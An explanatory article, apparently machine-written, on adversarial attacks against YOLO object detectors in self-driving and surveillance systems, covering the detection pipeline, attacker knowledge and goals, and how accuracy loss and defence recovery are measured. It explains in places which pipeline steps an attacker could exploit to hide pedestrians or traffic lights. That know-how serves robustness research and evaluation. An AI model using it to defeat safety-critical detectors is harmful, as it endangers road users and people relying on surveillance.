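# Robustness of real-time YOLO detectors to adversarial perturbation in driving and surveillance

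## How YOLO detectors work and where their errors become dangerous

Object detection means finding every object of interest in an image, drawing a box around each one and naming its class. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a family of object detectors that do this in a single pass through a neural network, fast enough to keep up with video. Engineers use YOLO models in self-driving software, robots and surveillance systems. Like other neural networks, these models can fail on inputs deliberately altered to make them fail. A faint pattern of noise over the whole image, or a printed sticker on a stop sign, may be enough to make the detector miss an object. Researchers call the ability to withstand such changes adversarial robustness. It matters most where software acts on detections before anyone has looked at them, as when a self-driving car brakes.

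YOLO models are very widely used. Ultralytics, the company behind several of the best-known versions, reports more than 358 million downloads of its software package and 4.6 billion uses a day in a press release carried by IT Business Net, *Ultralytics Launches Its Own Vision-Language Models* (2026). These self-reported figures cover all purposes, so they do not show how many YOLO models run where a failure could hurt someone.

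### From a camera frame to a list of objects

A frame usually passes through four steps: resizing, the network pass, a confidence threshold and non-maximum suppression. TIER IV, a Japanese company that helps develop the open-source driving software Autoware, timed them on a Jetson Xavier, a small Nvidia computer for vehicles and robots. Its 2023 slides on speeding up on-board neural networks, *Edge AIのためのDNN推論処理の最適化*, list 5 milliseconds for resizing a frame from 1920 × 1280 to 960 × 608 pixels, 11 for the pass through a small model, YOLOX-Tiny, and about 1 for the remaining steps. The total is about 17 milliseconds if the steps run one after another. A camera at 30 frames per second delivers a new frame every 33 milliseconds, so the margin shrinks quickly when one computer serves several cameras.

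Resizing the frame discards information. A distant traffic light 20 pixels wide in the original frame is about 10 pixels wide when it reaches the network.

The network then turns the image into a fixed number of candidate boxes, whatever the image contains. Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, divided the picture into a 7 × 7 grid and made each cell responsible for any object whose centre fell inside it. Each cell produced two boxes, so every image yielded 98 candidates. A box consisted of five numbers: the two coordinates of its centre, its width, its height and a confidence. The training target for the confidence was the probability that the box held any object, multiplied by the box's intersection over union (IoU) with the true box. IoU is the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that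 do not overlap. Each cell also produced a probability for each of 20 classes, on the assumption that an object was present. The final score of a box for a class was the product

Pr(class | object) × Pr(object) × IoU.

The middle factor became what later versions call objectness, a separate score for whether a candidate box contains an object of any kind.

Recent models follow the same plan with many more candidates. For an image of 640 × 640 pixels, Ultralytics documents 8,400 candidates for YOLO26, its current model. They come from grids of 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells, the finest of which is used for small objects. Each candidate has four numbers for the box and one score per class, which makes 84 numbers for a model with the 80 classes of COCO, a standard collection of labelled everyday photographs. YOLO26 has no objectness score, but YOLOX, a 2021 version that is common in driving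 software, still does. An attack can hide a candidate of any class by lowering its objectness score, but has to lower the class scores themselves if the model has no objectness score.

The confidence threshold comes next and removes most of the candidates. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) set it at 0.3 in *AdROD*, a study of a defence for self-driving cars, and described that value as common in the literature. Autoware's traffic-light detector also uses 0.3 by default, applied to objectness. At this threshold, lowering a pedestrian's score from 0.31 to 0.29 removes the pedestrian from the output, so an attacker does not need to drive the score to zero. Lowering the threshold would bring back some hidden objects, but it would also bring back many false detections, which, as Wu and colleagues point out, tend to have low scores too.

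The remaining boxes usually include several for the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) reduces these to one. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats this with the boxes that are left.

In a simple example, two pedestrians stand side by side and a detector produces three candidate boxes, each 100 pixels wide and 200 high, at the same vertical position. Box A starts at horizontal position 100 and scores 0.90. Box B starts at 110 and scores 0.75. Box C starts at 170 and scores 0.60. All three scores are above the threshold of 0.3.

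| Pair | Shared area | Area covered together | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90 × 200 = 18,000 | 40,000 − 18,000 = 22,000 | 0.82 |
| A and C | 30 × 200 = 6,000 | 40,000 − 6,000 = 34,000 | 0.18 |
| B and C | 40 × 200 = 8,000 | 40,000 − 8,000 = 32,000 | 0.25 |

With an IoU limit of 0.4, the value that Wu and colleagues used, NMS keeps A and C and deletes B as a duplicate, correctly leaving two pedestrians. With a limit of 0.15, it would also delete C, and the detector would miss a real person even without an attack. Autoware's traffic-light detector uses a limit of 0.65, which lets more overlapping boxes through.

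The duplicates also serve as backups. If a perturbation pushes A below the threshold but leaves B at 0.75, B takes A's place and the pedestrian stays in the output. To hide an object, an attack has to suppress every candidate that covers it reasonably well.

### One stage or two

YOLO is a one-stage detector, meaning that the network outputs boxes and classes together. The main alternatives in 2015 worked in two stages, first proposing regions that might hold an object and then classifying each region. In R-CNN, the model that established this approach, a separate algorithm proposed about 2,000 regions per image. A neural network extracted features from each region, a classifier scored them, another model adjusted the boxes, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) removed the duplicates. Redmon and colleagues reported that R-CNN took more than 40 seconds per image, while their own model processed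 45 images per second. Faster R-CNN later replaced the separate algorithm with a small proposal network that shares its features with the rest of the detector. This made two-stage detection much faster, though Redmon and colleagues still considered it too slow for real-time use.

The two designs also made different mistakes. The first YOLO placed its boxes less precisely than Fast R-CNN, an intermediate version of the two-stage design, and had trouble with small objects in groups, such as flocks of birds. But it made less than half as many background errors, or detections where there was no object. Redmon and colleagues attributed this to their network processing the whole image at once, whereas Fast R-CNN judges a region without its wider surroundings. Using this context can help on ordinary images, but it also means that pixels far from an object can influence whether the network detects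 it.

### From the first YOLO to YOLO26

Joseph Redmon and colleagues made the first three versions of YOLO, and unrelated companies and universities made most of the later ones under the same name. An architecture overview, *YOLO26* (2026), counts eleven versions between 2020 and early 2026. The table lists the versions that changed something important for robustness, along with a few other landmark versions.

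| Version | Year | Developer | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | 2015 | Redmon and colleagues | One pass over a grid of cells |
| YOLOv2 | 2016 | Redmon and Farhadi | Anchor boxes |
| YOLOv3 | 2018 | Redmon and Farhadi | Prediction at several scales |
| YOLOv4 | 2020 | Bochkovskiy and colleagues | New feature extractor, more varied training images |
| YOLOX | 2021 | Megvii | No anchor boxes |
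| YOLOv8 | 2023 | Ultralytics | No anchor boxes, no objectness score |
| YOLOv10 | 2024 | Tsinghua University | No NMS |
| YOLOv12 | 2025 | Tian, Ye and Doermann | Attention layers in place of many convolutions |
| YOLO26 | 2026 | Ultralytics | Choice between output with and without NMS |

Anchor boxes are preset shapes, some tall and some wide, that the network shifts and stretches to fit an object. Anchor-free versions predict a box's position and size directly. An attack whose objective uses anchors or objectness therefore needs rewriting for recent models. For the same reason, a result on YOLOv3 may not hold for YOLOv8.

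Removing NMS took a change in training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *YOLOv10*, explain that YOLO training normally counts several candidates as correct for each real object. This gives the network more to learn from, but it also teaches the network to produce duplicates. If training accepts only one candidate per object, the duplicates disappear and accuracy suffers. Wang and colleagues trained two output branches, or heads, on top of the same network: a one-to-many head that learns from several candidates per object and a one-to-one head that learns from the best one. After training they threw away the one-to-many head. Both heads rank candidates with the same formula,

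m = s × p^α × IoU^β,

where p is the class score, IoU measures the overlap with the true box, s records whether the candidate's reference point lies inside the object, and α and β set the balance between a good label and a good position. With equal values of α and β in both heads, the candidate that is best for one is also best for the other, and the two do not pull the shared network in different directions. One of the resulting models matched the accuracy of a YOLOv9 model with 46% less delay.

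YOLO26, which Ultralytics released in January 2026, has both heads and keeps both. It was still the company's newest release in late November 2026, when Ultralytics described its successor, YOLO27, as in final development with no launch date. In August 2026 the Ultralytics documentation described YOLO26 as free of NMS by default. By November the default was the one-to-many head with NMS, because it scores 0.6 to 0.8 points higher in mean average precision (mAP), the standard measure of detection accuracy. The one-to-one head returns at most 300 detections and skips the overlap test. Several formats for phone and embedded chips, including Edge TPU and Qualcomm's QNN, cannot run the one-to-one head and use the one with NMS instead.

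A YOLO detector's version name does not determine which steps a frame goes through. Two products with identical YOLO26 weights can differ in whether they run non-maximum suppression (NMS), and an attack on NMS would affect only the product that runs it. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that most YOLO detectors still depend on NMS.

### What acts on the detections

A detector outputs a list of boxes, classes and scores. Whether an error in that list causes harm depends on the software that receives it.

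In a self-driving car, the list normally goes to a tracker, which links detections across frames, gives each object an identity and estimates its speed. A prediction module then estimates where the objects will go, and a planner chooses the car's path. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* documents this chain for version 2.0.0. Autoware's tracker accepts up to twelve streams of detections, publishes ten times a second and keeps an object that one detector briefly misses, so a single bad frame has little effect. A longer miss is more dangerous, because the tracker eventually deletes objects that no detector confirms, and a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 14 metres every second.

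Autoware's default set-up detects vehicles and pedestrians without a camera, using LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures shape and distance. It uses YOLOX to locate traffic lights. The software uses a map to estimate roughly where each light should appear in the image, YOLOX finds the exact position within that area, and a second network classifies the colour from the cropped image. Later steps combine several cameras and add signals that the traffic lights transmit by radio, where these exist. In optional set-ups with both cameras and LiDAR, YOLOX also helps label objects by giving each cluster of laser points the class of the YOLOX box it falls into. An older *tensorrt yolox* page from Autoware lists cars, trucks, bicycles and pedestrians among the targets.

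An attack on the camera would affect different parts of the same car differently. The laser scanner can still register a pedestrian whom YOLOX misses, but it cannot tell whether a traffic light is red. However, because the map already contains the traffic light, Autoware's detector returns a box of zero size when it fails to find the light, and later software can recognise this as a failure.

Baidu's driving software, Apollo, has used more than one YOLO model. According to Apollo's documentation, version 2.5 used a YOLO network as the basis for detecting both objects and lane lines. As of October 2023, YOLOX was the first stage of the camera detection component, according to a note in Apollo's copy of the YOLOX code. Apollo has also offered a different camera detector, SMOKE (documented on the page *Camera Perception*), so knowing that a vehicle runs Apollo is not enough to tell which model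 it uses.

Surveillance systems use the same kind of list differently. An alarm may fire when a box of class "person" appears inside a fenced area at night. A counter may tally the people who cross a line, and a search index may store each detection so that an operator can later find all red cars from a certain afternoon. These systems tolerate delay better than driving systems do, but they often have no second sensor. If the detector misses an intruder throughout a visit, no alarm fires and the index has no entry, even though the recording shows the intruder clearly.

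Outsiders can inspect Autoware and Apollo in this way because both projects publish their code and documentation. When a manufacturer sells a car or camera with closed software and does not name its detector, outsiders cannot tell whether the product uses a YOLO model, a modified one or something else. Results on public YOLO models are then weak evidence about that product until somebody tests it directly.

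### Why these errors are a safety concern

The most basic reason is that the detector's output doesn't show that an object was missed. When all candidates for an object fall below the threshold, the output is the same as if the object were absent, with no warning or low-confidence entry. Later software can detect the miss only if it has other evidence of the object, from a map, another sensor or an existing track. Wu and colleagues use existing tracks in one mode of their defence, which switches on when a tracked object disappears abruptly. This mode does not switch on for an object that the attack hides from its first appearance, because the object was never tracked.

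In the basic YOLO pipeline, a single pass over the image produces all the candidate detections. Later steps only delete some of these candidates and do not recheck the image for missed objects.

Speed adds a further pressure, because it leads engineers to small models. The Ultralytics figures for YOLO26 without NMS show the trade:

| Model | Parameters | mAP on COCO | Time on a T4 graphics processor | Time on a server processor |
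|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26n (smallest) | 2.4 million | 40.1 | 1.7 ms | 38.9 ms |
| YOLO26x (largest) | 55.7 million | 56.9 | 11.8 ms | 525.8 ms |

A device without a graphics processor could not run the largest model on live video. Small models are less accurate on ordinary images, and there is some evidence that larger models also withstand attacks better. *Delving into YOLO Object Detection Models* (Apostolidis and Papakostas, 2025) found the large variants of YOLOX especially robust among the YOLO models it compared. Limited computing power also restricts defences. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, Wu and colleagues ran a single small YOLO model at 66.9 frames per second, but a group of ten models, which would be harder to fool, ran at 5.4.

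Finally, the models are easy to obtain. Anyone can download trained YOLO26 weights with one line of code. Autoware publishes its traffic-light detector, which TIER IV adapted using about 17,000 of its own images of Japanese traffic lights. Autoware's set-up process also downloads a sample YOLOX-Tiny model. Open access lets independent researchers find weaknesses, but it also lets attackers practise on a model in private for as long as they need before approaching a real car or camera.

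None of this establishes that one-stage detectors are inherently weaker than two-stage ones. Faster R-CNN also uses a confidence threshold and NMS, and it too gives no indication when it misses an object. Its second stage examines regions more closely, but only those the first stage proposed, so if an attack prevents a region from being proposed, the second stage can't examine it. Showing inherent weakness would require testing both kinds of model with the same attack, at the same strength and on the same images.

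Some related evidence suggests the opposite. Apostolidis and Papakostas cite a benchmark by Liu and colleagues in which YOLO models generally handled common image corruptions, such as blur and fog, better than two-stage models did. These corruptions are not chosen to defeat a particular model, so the result does not apply to attacks. Robustness may also depend on something other than the number of stages. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, found that modern attacks transferred poorly to detectors built on transformers, a type of network that relates all parts of an image to one another. They class the best-known transformer detector, DETR, as one-stage.

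### What an attacker can change, know and achieve

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image or a scene that somebody has chosen in order to make a model err. Winter and colleagues give the usual formal definition. Training adjusts the parameters θ of a model so that its loss L, a measure of error, becomes small on images x with correct labels y. An attack leaves the parameters alone and searches for a change δ to the image that makes the loss large:

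maximise L(x + δ, θ, y), subject to |δ| ≤ ε for every pixel value.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.03 allows each value to change by about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, which is hard to see. A detector's loss typically has separate terms for class, box position and, in models that use it, objectness. An attacker can aim for a particular kind of error by choosing which term to increase.

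A limit on how much each pixel can change suits attacks that spread over the whole image, which require access to the digital image between the camera and the network. An adversarial patch instead completely replaces a limited area, and the attacker can print it and stick it on an object. The limits that matter for a patch are its size, its placement, and whether its colours and details survive printing, distance and changing light.

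Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the architecture and all the parameters, and can calculate exactly how each pixel affects the loss. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and observe the results. Winter and colleagues use "grey-box" for cases in between, such as a known architecture with unknown parameters. Apostolidis and Papakostas regard the black-box setting as the realistic one for proprietary systems. That is reasonable, but less so when the system runs published weights.

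An attack transfers if it was built on one model and still works on another. Attackers can therefore develop an attack on a public YOLO model and use it against one they cannot inspect. Some attackers use several models at once to build the perturbation, so that it depends less on the peculiarities of any single model. How well attacks transfer varies greatly between pairs of models, so it has to be measured for each pair.

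An adaptive attack takes the defence into account as well as the detector. Wu and colleagues tested a weaker attacker, who optimised a patch against the unprotected detector, and a stronger, adaptive one, who knew the whole defence except the random numbers it draws while running. The difference matters when judging any claim about protection, because a defence may stop an attack only because the attacker did not know about it.

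The possible outcomes follow from the pipeline, and the two pedestrians from the NMS example can illustrate them.

- **Missed object.** The scores of A and B both fall below 0.3, and the first pedestrian is gone.
- **Mislabelled object.** The box stays in place but its highest class score is now for something else. In a targeted attack the attacker decides which class that is.
- **Misplaced object.** The label is right and the box has moved or changed size. This can look harmless, but in Autoware's traffic-light chain a misplaced box would make the colour classifier read the wrong part of the image.
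- **Invented object.** A candidate over empty road rises above the threshold. A car may brake for nothing, and a guard who receives enough false alarms may stop responding to them.
- **Delay.** The detections may even be correct, but they arrive too late to use. One way to cause this is to flood NMS with candidates.

Many attacks cause a detector to miss some objects and mislabel or invent others in the same frame. Studies differ in which of these errors they count as success. Wu and colleagues count missed, mislabelled and badly placed objects but not invented ones, because they are concerned with a car that fails to react to something real. A study of false alarms would count almost the opposite. Two attack success rates are therefore comparable only if both studies counted the same outcomes.

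## How lost and recovered accuracy are measured

Studies of attacks on YOLO detectors usually report the damage as a fall in mean average precision (mAP), and studies of defences report how far the score rises again. The score builds on two simpler quantities. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that the detector finds. If TP is the number of correct detections (true positives), FP the number of false ones and FN the number of missed objects, then

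precision = TP / (TP + FP) and recall = TP / (TP + FN).

### From single detections to mAP

A detection is correct if it has the right class and its intersection over union (IoU) with a real object reaches a set threshold, often 0.5. *One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual matching rule, in which each real object can match only one detection. If several boxes qualify, the one with the highest score counts as correct and the rest are false positives.

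Suppose a few street images contain four pedestrians and a detector returns five boxes of class "person". The table ranks the boxes by score and marks a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

| Score | What the box covers | IoU | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | First pedestrian | 0.92 | Yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.85 | Second pedestrian | 0.81 | Yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
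| 0.70 | A signpost | 0 | No | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | Third pedestrian | 0.62 | Yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.40 | A shadow | 0 | No | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Each row gives the precision and recall that the detector would have if its confidence threshold admitted that box and every box above it. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision can go down and up again along the list, so the usual procedure first replaces each value with the highest precision at the same or any greater recall. Here that gives 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, and 0 beyond, because the detector never finds the fourth pedestrian. The area is

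AP = 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69.

The mean of AP over all classes is mAP. With a single class, as here, the two are equal.

Software differs slightly in how it calculates the area under the curve. The COCO evaluation code samples the curve at 101 recall levels and would give 0.691 instead of 0.688. A difference of 0.003 rarely matters, but some defences have improved accuracy by little more than that.

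Average precision (AP) ignores false detections that score below the last correct one, because they do not change the area under the precision-recall curve. The COCO rules also consider at most 100 detections per image, so an attack that floods the output with low-scoring false boxes may hardly lower AP.

The IoU limit determines how exact a box has to be. mAP@50 is the score at a limit of 0.50, and mAP@75 is the score at 0.75. COCO's main score is the average over ten limits, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. In the example, AP is 0.69 at the first three limits. From 0.65 to 0.80, the third pedestrian's box no longer counts and AP is 0.50. At 0.85 and 0.90, only the first box still counts and AP is 0.25. At 0.95, AP is 0. The average over the ten limits is 0.46.

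Papers use "mAP" for different versions of the metric. Ultralytics averages its YOLO26 figures over the ten overlap limits, while Winter and colleagues calculate mAP at 0.5 alone. Their score of 75.8 for the much older YOLOv3 therefore can't be compared directly with the 56.9 for the largest YOLO26 model. The two scores also come from different test images.

### How an attack moves each score

Three hypothetical attacks on the same five detections show how far the accuracy scores can diverge. The first shifts the boxes, lowering the IoU of the three correct ones to 0.67, 0.62 and 0.53. The second removes the box on the third pedestrian. The last multiplies every confidence score by 0.3, which lowers the highest to 0.285.

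| Attack | mAP@50 | mAP@75 | Average over ten limits | Pedestrians with a box at a threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 3 of 4 |
| Shifts the boxes | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 3 of 4 |
| Hides the third pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 2 of 4 |
| Cuts all confidence scores | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0 of 4 |

Shifting the boxes leaves mAP@50 unchanged but reduces mAP@75 to zero. Hiding a pedestrian is probably more dangerous for a car, but it doesn't change mAP@75, because the pedestrian's box was too loose to count at that threshold even before the attack.

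The last row is the most troubling. AP depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their values, as *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018), an earlier paper from the same group, also points out. A system with a threshold of 0.3 would be left with no detections, while all three versions of mAP stayed the same. A real attack would not lower every score by the same factor, but mAP will understate the effect of any attack that lowers scores without reordering them much. A study can guard against this by reporting recall and false detections at the deployed system's threshold.

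### Relative drop and recovery fraction

Two ratios make results on different models easier to compare:

relative drop = (clean − attacked) / clean

recovery fraction = (defended − attacked) / (clean − attacked)

The recovery fraction is (defended − attacked) / (clean − attacked), where "clean" is the score on unaltered images, "attacked" is the score on attacked images without a defence, and "defended" is the score on attacked images with one. A fraction of 0 means that the defence restored none of the lost accuracy, and 1 means that it restored all of it. The fraction is negative if the defence lowered the score further. It becomes unstable when an attack does little damage, because the denominator is then close to zero.

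The share of lost accuracy that a defence recovers should be calculated from the original detector's clean score. Suppose an attack lowers a model's score from 0.50 to 0.20, and a retrained model scores 0.40 on clean images and 0.35 on attacked ones. Retraining has recovered 0.15 of the lost 0.30, or 50%. Using the retrained model's clean score would reduce the loss to 0.20 and raise the figure to 75%, making the defence look better because it lowered accuracy on clean images.

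An experiment by Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, shows how much the choice of ratio matters. They ran a pretrained YOLOv5 model on 999 vehicle-related photographs from COCO, then added Perlin noise, a texture that graphics programmers use to imitate natural surfaces. As a defence, they passed the noisy images through an autoencoder, a network that encodes an image and then rebuilds it. The first three columns of figures below are theirs, and the ratios are calculated from them.

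| Score | Clean | Noise | Noise and autoencoder | Relative drop | Gain over the attacked score | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP, ten limits | 0.289 | 0.164 | 0.170 | 43.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| mAP@50 | 0.486 | 0.278 | 0.308 | 42.8% | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| mAP@75 | 0.300 | 0.168 | 0.160 | 44.0% | −4.8% | −6.1% |

Song and colleagues report "3.7% recovery", which is the gain of 0.006 divided by the attacked score of 0.164. Dividing the gain by the 0.125 lost to the noise instead gives a recovery of 4.8%. The two figures are close here but can differ widely. If an attack lowered mAP from 0.50 to 0.02 and a defence raised it to 0.04, the gain over the attacked score would be 100%, but the defence would have recovered about 4% of the lost mAP.

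The noise lowered all three scores by nearly the same proportion. The autoencoder restored about a seventh of the loss in mAP@50 but lowered mAP@75 further. Song and colleagues attribute this to fine detail that the autoencoder loses when it rebuilds the image. With the autoencoder, the detector draws roughly correct boxes around more vehicles but precise boxes around fewer. That might suit an alarm that only needs to detect a vehicle, but it would be a poor fit for traffic lights, where later software reads the colour from the cropped box.

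### Testing a claim of recovery

A rise in mAP alone does not show that a defence has removed an attack. The same experiment illustrates this, because it lacks several of the controls needed to tell whether the attack was removed.

One is an attack that somebody has actually optimised. Song and colleagues altered each image x according to

x′ = x + ε · sign(N),

where N is the Perlin noise and ε its strength. Neither the detector's loss nor its output appears in the formula, so the procedure does not search for a pattern that this YOLOv5 model handles badly. The result shows how the model copes with one particular texture, and an attacker who could calculate gradients would probably do more damage with changes of the same size. A convincing test would include such an attack, along with plain random noise of equal strength. If random noise did as much harm as the attack, the experiment would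 be measuring general sensitivity to noise.

The study also used a single noise setting, with a maximum change of 30, which is about 12% of the range on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Because the formula keeps only the sign of the noise, nearly every pixel changes by the full amount. A defence that works at one noise strength can fail at another, so recovery fractions need to be reported at several strengths.

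Song and colleagues do not report a score for clean images passed through the autoencoder, which is the most useful missing measurement and the easiest to make. A complete comparison has four conditions, clean and attacked images, each with and without the defence, and they report the other three. If clean images scored 0.175 after passing through the autoencoder, the defended score of 0.170 would mean that the autoencoder removed nearly all of the effect of the noise but damaged every image. If clean images scored 0.28 instead, the autoencoder would be harmless but would let most of the noise through. These two faults need opposite repairs, and readers cannot tell from the published figures which one is present. The clean score also matters because almost every frame that a deployed camera records is free of attacks.

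The autoencoder's training gives some reason to suspect that noise gets through. It was trained only to reproduce its input, on 18,135 clean images of 400 × 400 pixels, so nothing rewarded it for removing noise. Its internal form is also larger than the image, with 200 × 200 × 32 = 1,280,000 numbers (32 channels at half the resolution) compared with 400 × 400 × 3 = 480,000. The network therefore has ample room to carry noise, whereas such a defence relies on an internal form too small to hold anything except the regular structure of clean images. Training on pairs of noisy and clean images would reward noise removal, though the test would then need kinds of noise that were absent from training.

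A defence should also recover more accuracy than simple changes that aren't designed as defences. Winter and colleagues found two such changes that work surprisingly well. One published attack lowered the mAP of DETR, the transformer detector, from 80.3 to 13.2, and resizing the attacked images to their original dimensions raised it to 66.6, a recovery fraction of about 80%. A defence that happens to resize its input could therefore seem effective because of the resizing alone. They also fine-tuned YOLOv3 on ordinary, unattacked images resembling the test set, which raised its mAP under a mislabelling attack from 22.0 to 48.7 and recovered half of the lost accuracy. Filters should therefore be compared with resizing or mild blurring, and retraining defences with the same amount of retraining on clean images.

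The hardest control is an adaptive attack, in which someone who knows about the autoencoder treats it and the detector as one network and calculates how each pixel affects the final output. Some perturbations will survive the rebuilding, and the attacker can search for those. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this case and tried only one noise configuration. They describe their result as a partial defence, which is fair for mAP@50.

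A gain of 0.006 on 999 images should be reported with an error range. Retraining the autoencoder from several random starting points and repeatedly sampling from the test images would show whether the gain exceeds chance variation. Without that, the 4.8% is compatible with no overall effect.

### Separating the kinds of error

Even in a well-controlled test, mAP does not show which kinds of errors a detector made. Oksuz and colleagues give an example of three sets of detections with identical AP. In the first, the detector finds every object, but half of its boxes are false. In the second, every box is correct, but half of the objects are missed. In the third, the boxes are imprecise. False boxes would be the worst of these errors for a guard who answers alarms, and missed objects would be the worst for a pedestrian.

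Their alternative, the LRP error, works at a fixed confidence threshold and adds up all three faults. With an IoU limit of 0.5, it is

LRP = [sum of (1 − IoU) / 0.5 over the correct boxes + FP + FN] / (TP + FP + FN).

The error runs from 0 for perfect output to 1 when no box is correct. For the five detections at a threshold of 0.3, the imprecision of the three correct boxes adds 1.3, the two false boxes add 2 and the missed pedestrian adds 1, so the error is 4.3 / 6 = 0.72. The attack that cuts all confidence scores raises the error to 1 but leaves mAP unchanged. Shifting the boxes raises it to 0.89, while hiding a pedestrian raises it only to 0.76. In a safety study, hiding a pedestrian should probably raise the error more than shifting the boxes. Oksuz and colleagues allow for different weights, but whoever uses them has to choose and justify them.

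Winter and colleagues measure how well a detector locates objects separately from how well it classifies them. Their APloc is average precision with all classes merged into one, so a pedestrian labelled as a bicycle still counts as found. Their classification success ratio (CSR) is the fraction of all real objects that are correctly labelled by the highest-scoring box that sufficiently overlaps them. A mislabelling attack on YOLOv3 cut CSR by 51.0% but APloc by only 19.5%, as one would expect if the detector still located most objects but misnamed many.

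CSR depends on location more than its name suggests. An object with no box stays in the denominator and counts as a failure, so hiding objects lowers CSR just as mislabelling them does. Dividing by the number of objects found would isolate labelling errors. CSR also ignores false boxes. It is therefore most informative when reported with APloc and a count of false detections.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that mAP can overstate the danger to pedestrians. A patch may break one good box into several small ones, or leave a single box that covers only the upper body. If none of these reaches an IoU of 0.5, the person counts as missed and the boxes count as false alarms. The paper argues that a car would still brake, because the detector still reports a person there. This is plausible for a simple decision to stop,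 but less convincing for software that estimates distance from the height or lower edge of a box, because a box around only the upper body can make the person seem farther away.

### Why attack success rates rarely match

Many studies report an attack success rate instead of mAP, or alongside it. They count different outcomes as success and apply different IoU limits and confidence thresholds. Winter and colleagues list some of the definitions in use. One attack counts as successful if the victim object receives the attacker's chosen label in a box with an IoU above 0.3. In a study of hiding attacks, a detection survives if its IoU exceeds 0.5 and its confidence exceeds a threshold that varies with the detector. An attack on box positions counts as successful only if an object has lost its correct box and a misplaced box with the same label is present.

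Whether a study counts objects or images can matter even more. Cao and colleagues define the ordinary attack success rate as the share of real objects without a correct box, or 1 − TP / (number of real objects). They also propose a stricter test for each person, under which the attack succeeds only if no predicted box touches that person. But they count an image as a success if the attack succeeds on even one person in it. *DETOUR* (2026), a study of backdoors, which are weaknesses that an attacker plants in a model during training, applies a much stricter rule for one of its goals and requires the detector to miss every real object in the image.

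Take ten images with five people in each, and an attack that completely hides one person per image and leaves the rest alone.

| Definition of success | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A person has no correct box | 10 of 50 people | 20% |
| At least one person in the image has no box touching them | 10 of 10 images | 100% |
| The detector finds nobody in the image | 0 of 10 images | 0% |

All three rates describe the same output. The rule that a person counts as hidden only if no box touches them has its own weakness in crowds, because a neighbour's box may overlap someone the detector has missed, and that person is then counted as seen.

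Some of the failures may also be unrelated to the attack, since detectors miss some distant or half-hidden people even without a patch. *AdvScene* (2026), which tests printed patches from many viewpoints, therefore adds a measure called attack gain, which isolates the additional failures that the patch causes. If the detector in the example had already missed five of the 50 people without a patch, the patch would have raised the miss rate from 10% to 20%, and the 20% success rate would be twice the patch's actual effect. A harmless patch of the same size is another useful control, since any object stuck on a person covers part of them.

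Mislabelling creates a similar problem, because an attack may add a box with the wrong label while the correct box remains. *BadDet+* (2026), another backdoor study, points out that a success rate based on the wrong label counts this as a full success. It adds a true detection rate, which measures how often the detector still reports the real object. For a stop sign, the car's software receives two conflicting reports if the correct box remains, but only a false one if it disappears.

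### False alarms and misses in a row

Surveillance needs separate measures of false detections. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025), a study of cameras in shops without staff, judged mAP and average recall insufficient for comparing patches that hide goods, create false detections or change labels. It added rates of true and false detections, and a check on whether the boxes a patch produces have a believable size and shape, because a separate anomaly detector might catch an absurdly small box.

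A low rate of false detections per image can still produce many false alarms. A camera that analyses 10 frames per second processes 864,000 frames a day. If the detector falsely reports an intruder in one frame in 10,000, and each report triggers an alarm, the guard receives about 86 false alarms a day. For this use, false alarms per camera per day is a more informative measure than precision.

For cars, the order of the misses matters as much as their number, because a tracker can bridge only short gaps. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 60 of 300 frames recorded over 10 seconds. Recall is 80% whether the misses fall on every fifth frame or form a single two-second gap. The mAP can also be identical, because it treats every frame as a separate image. Video tests should therefore report the longest run of misses, the time until the first detection, and how often a run of misses is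 too long for the tracker to bridge. These figures depend on the frame rate and the tracker, so a study has to state both.

### How large a perturbation is

A fall in accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the change that caused it. For perturbations spread over the whole image, researchers most often report the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so it reflects both how much of the image has changed and how strongly. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) runs the original and altered images through a trained network and measures the distance between the features it computes for each. Its designers found that such distances agree with human judgements of similarity better than traditional measures do.

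Winter and colleagues measured the images that four published attacks produced. The table lists the attacks by name, and ε is the strength setting in each attack's own software. Pixel values run from 0 to 255.

| Attack | L∞ | L2 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSFD, built on YOLOv3 | 7 | 8,256 | 0.20 |
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 10 | 4,224 | 0.11 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 30 | 12,339 | 0.40 |
| CAA, ε = 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.13 |
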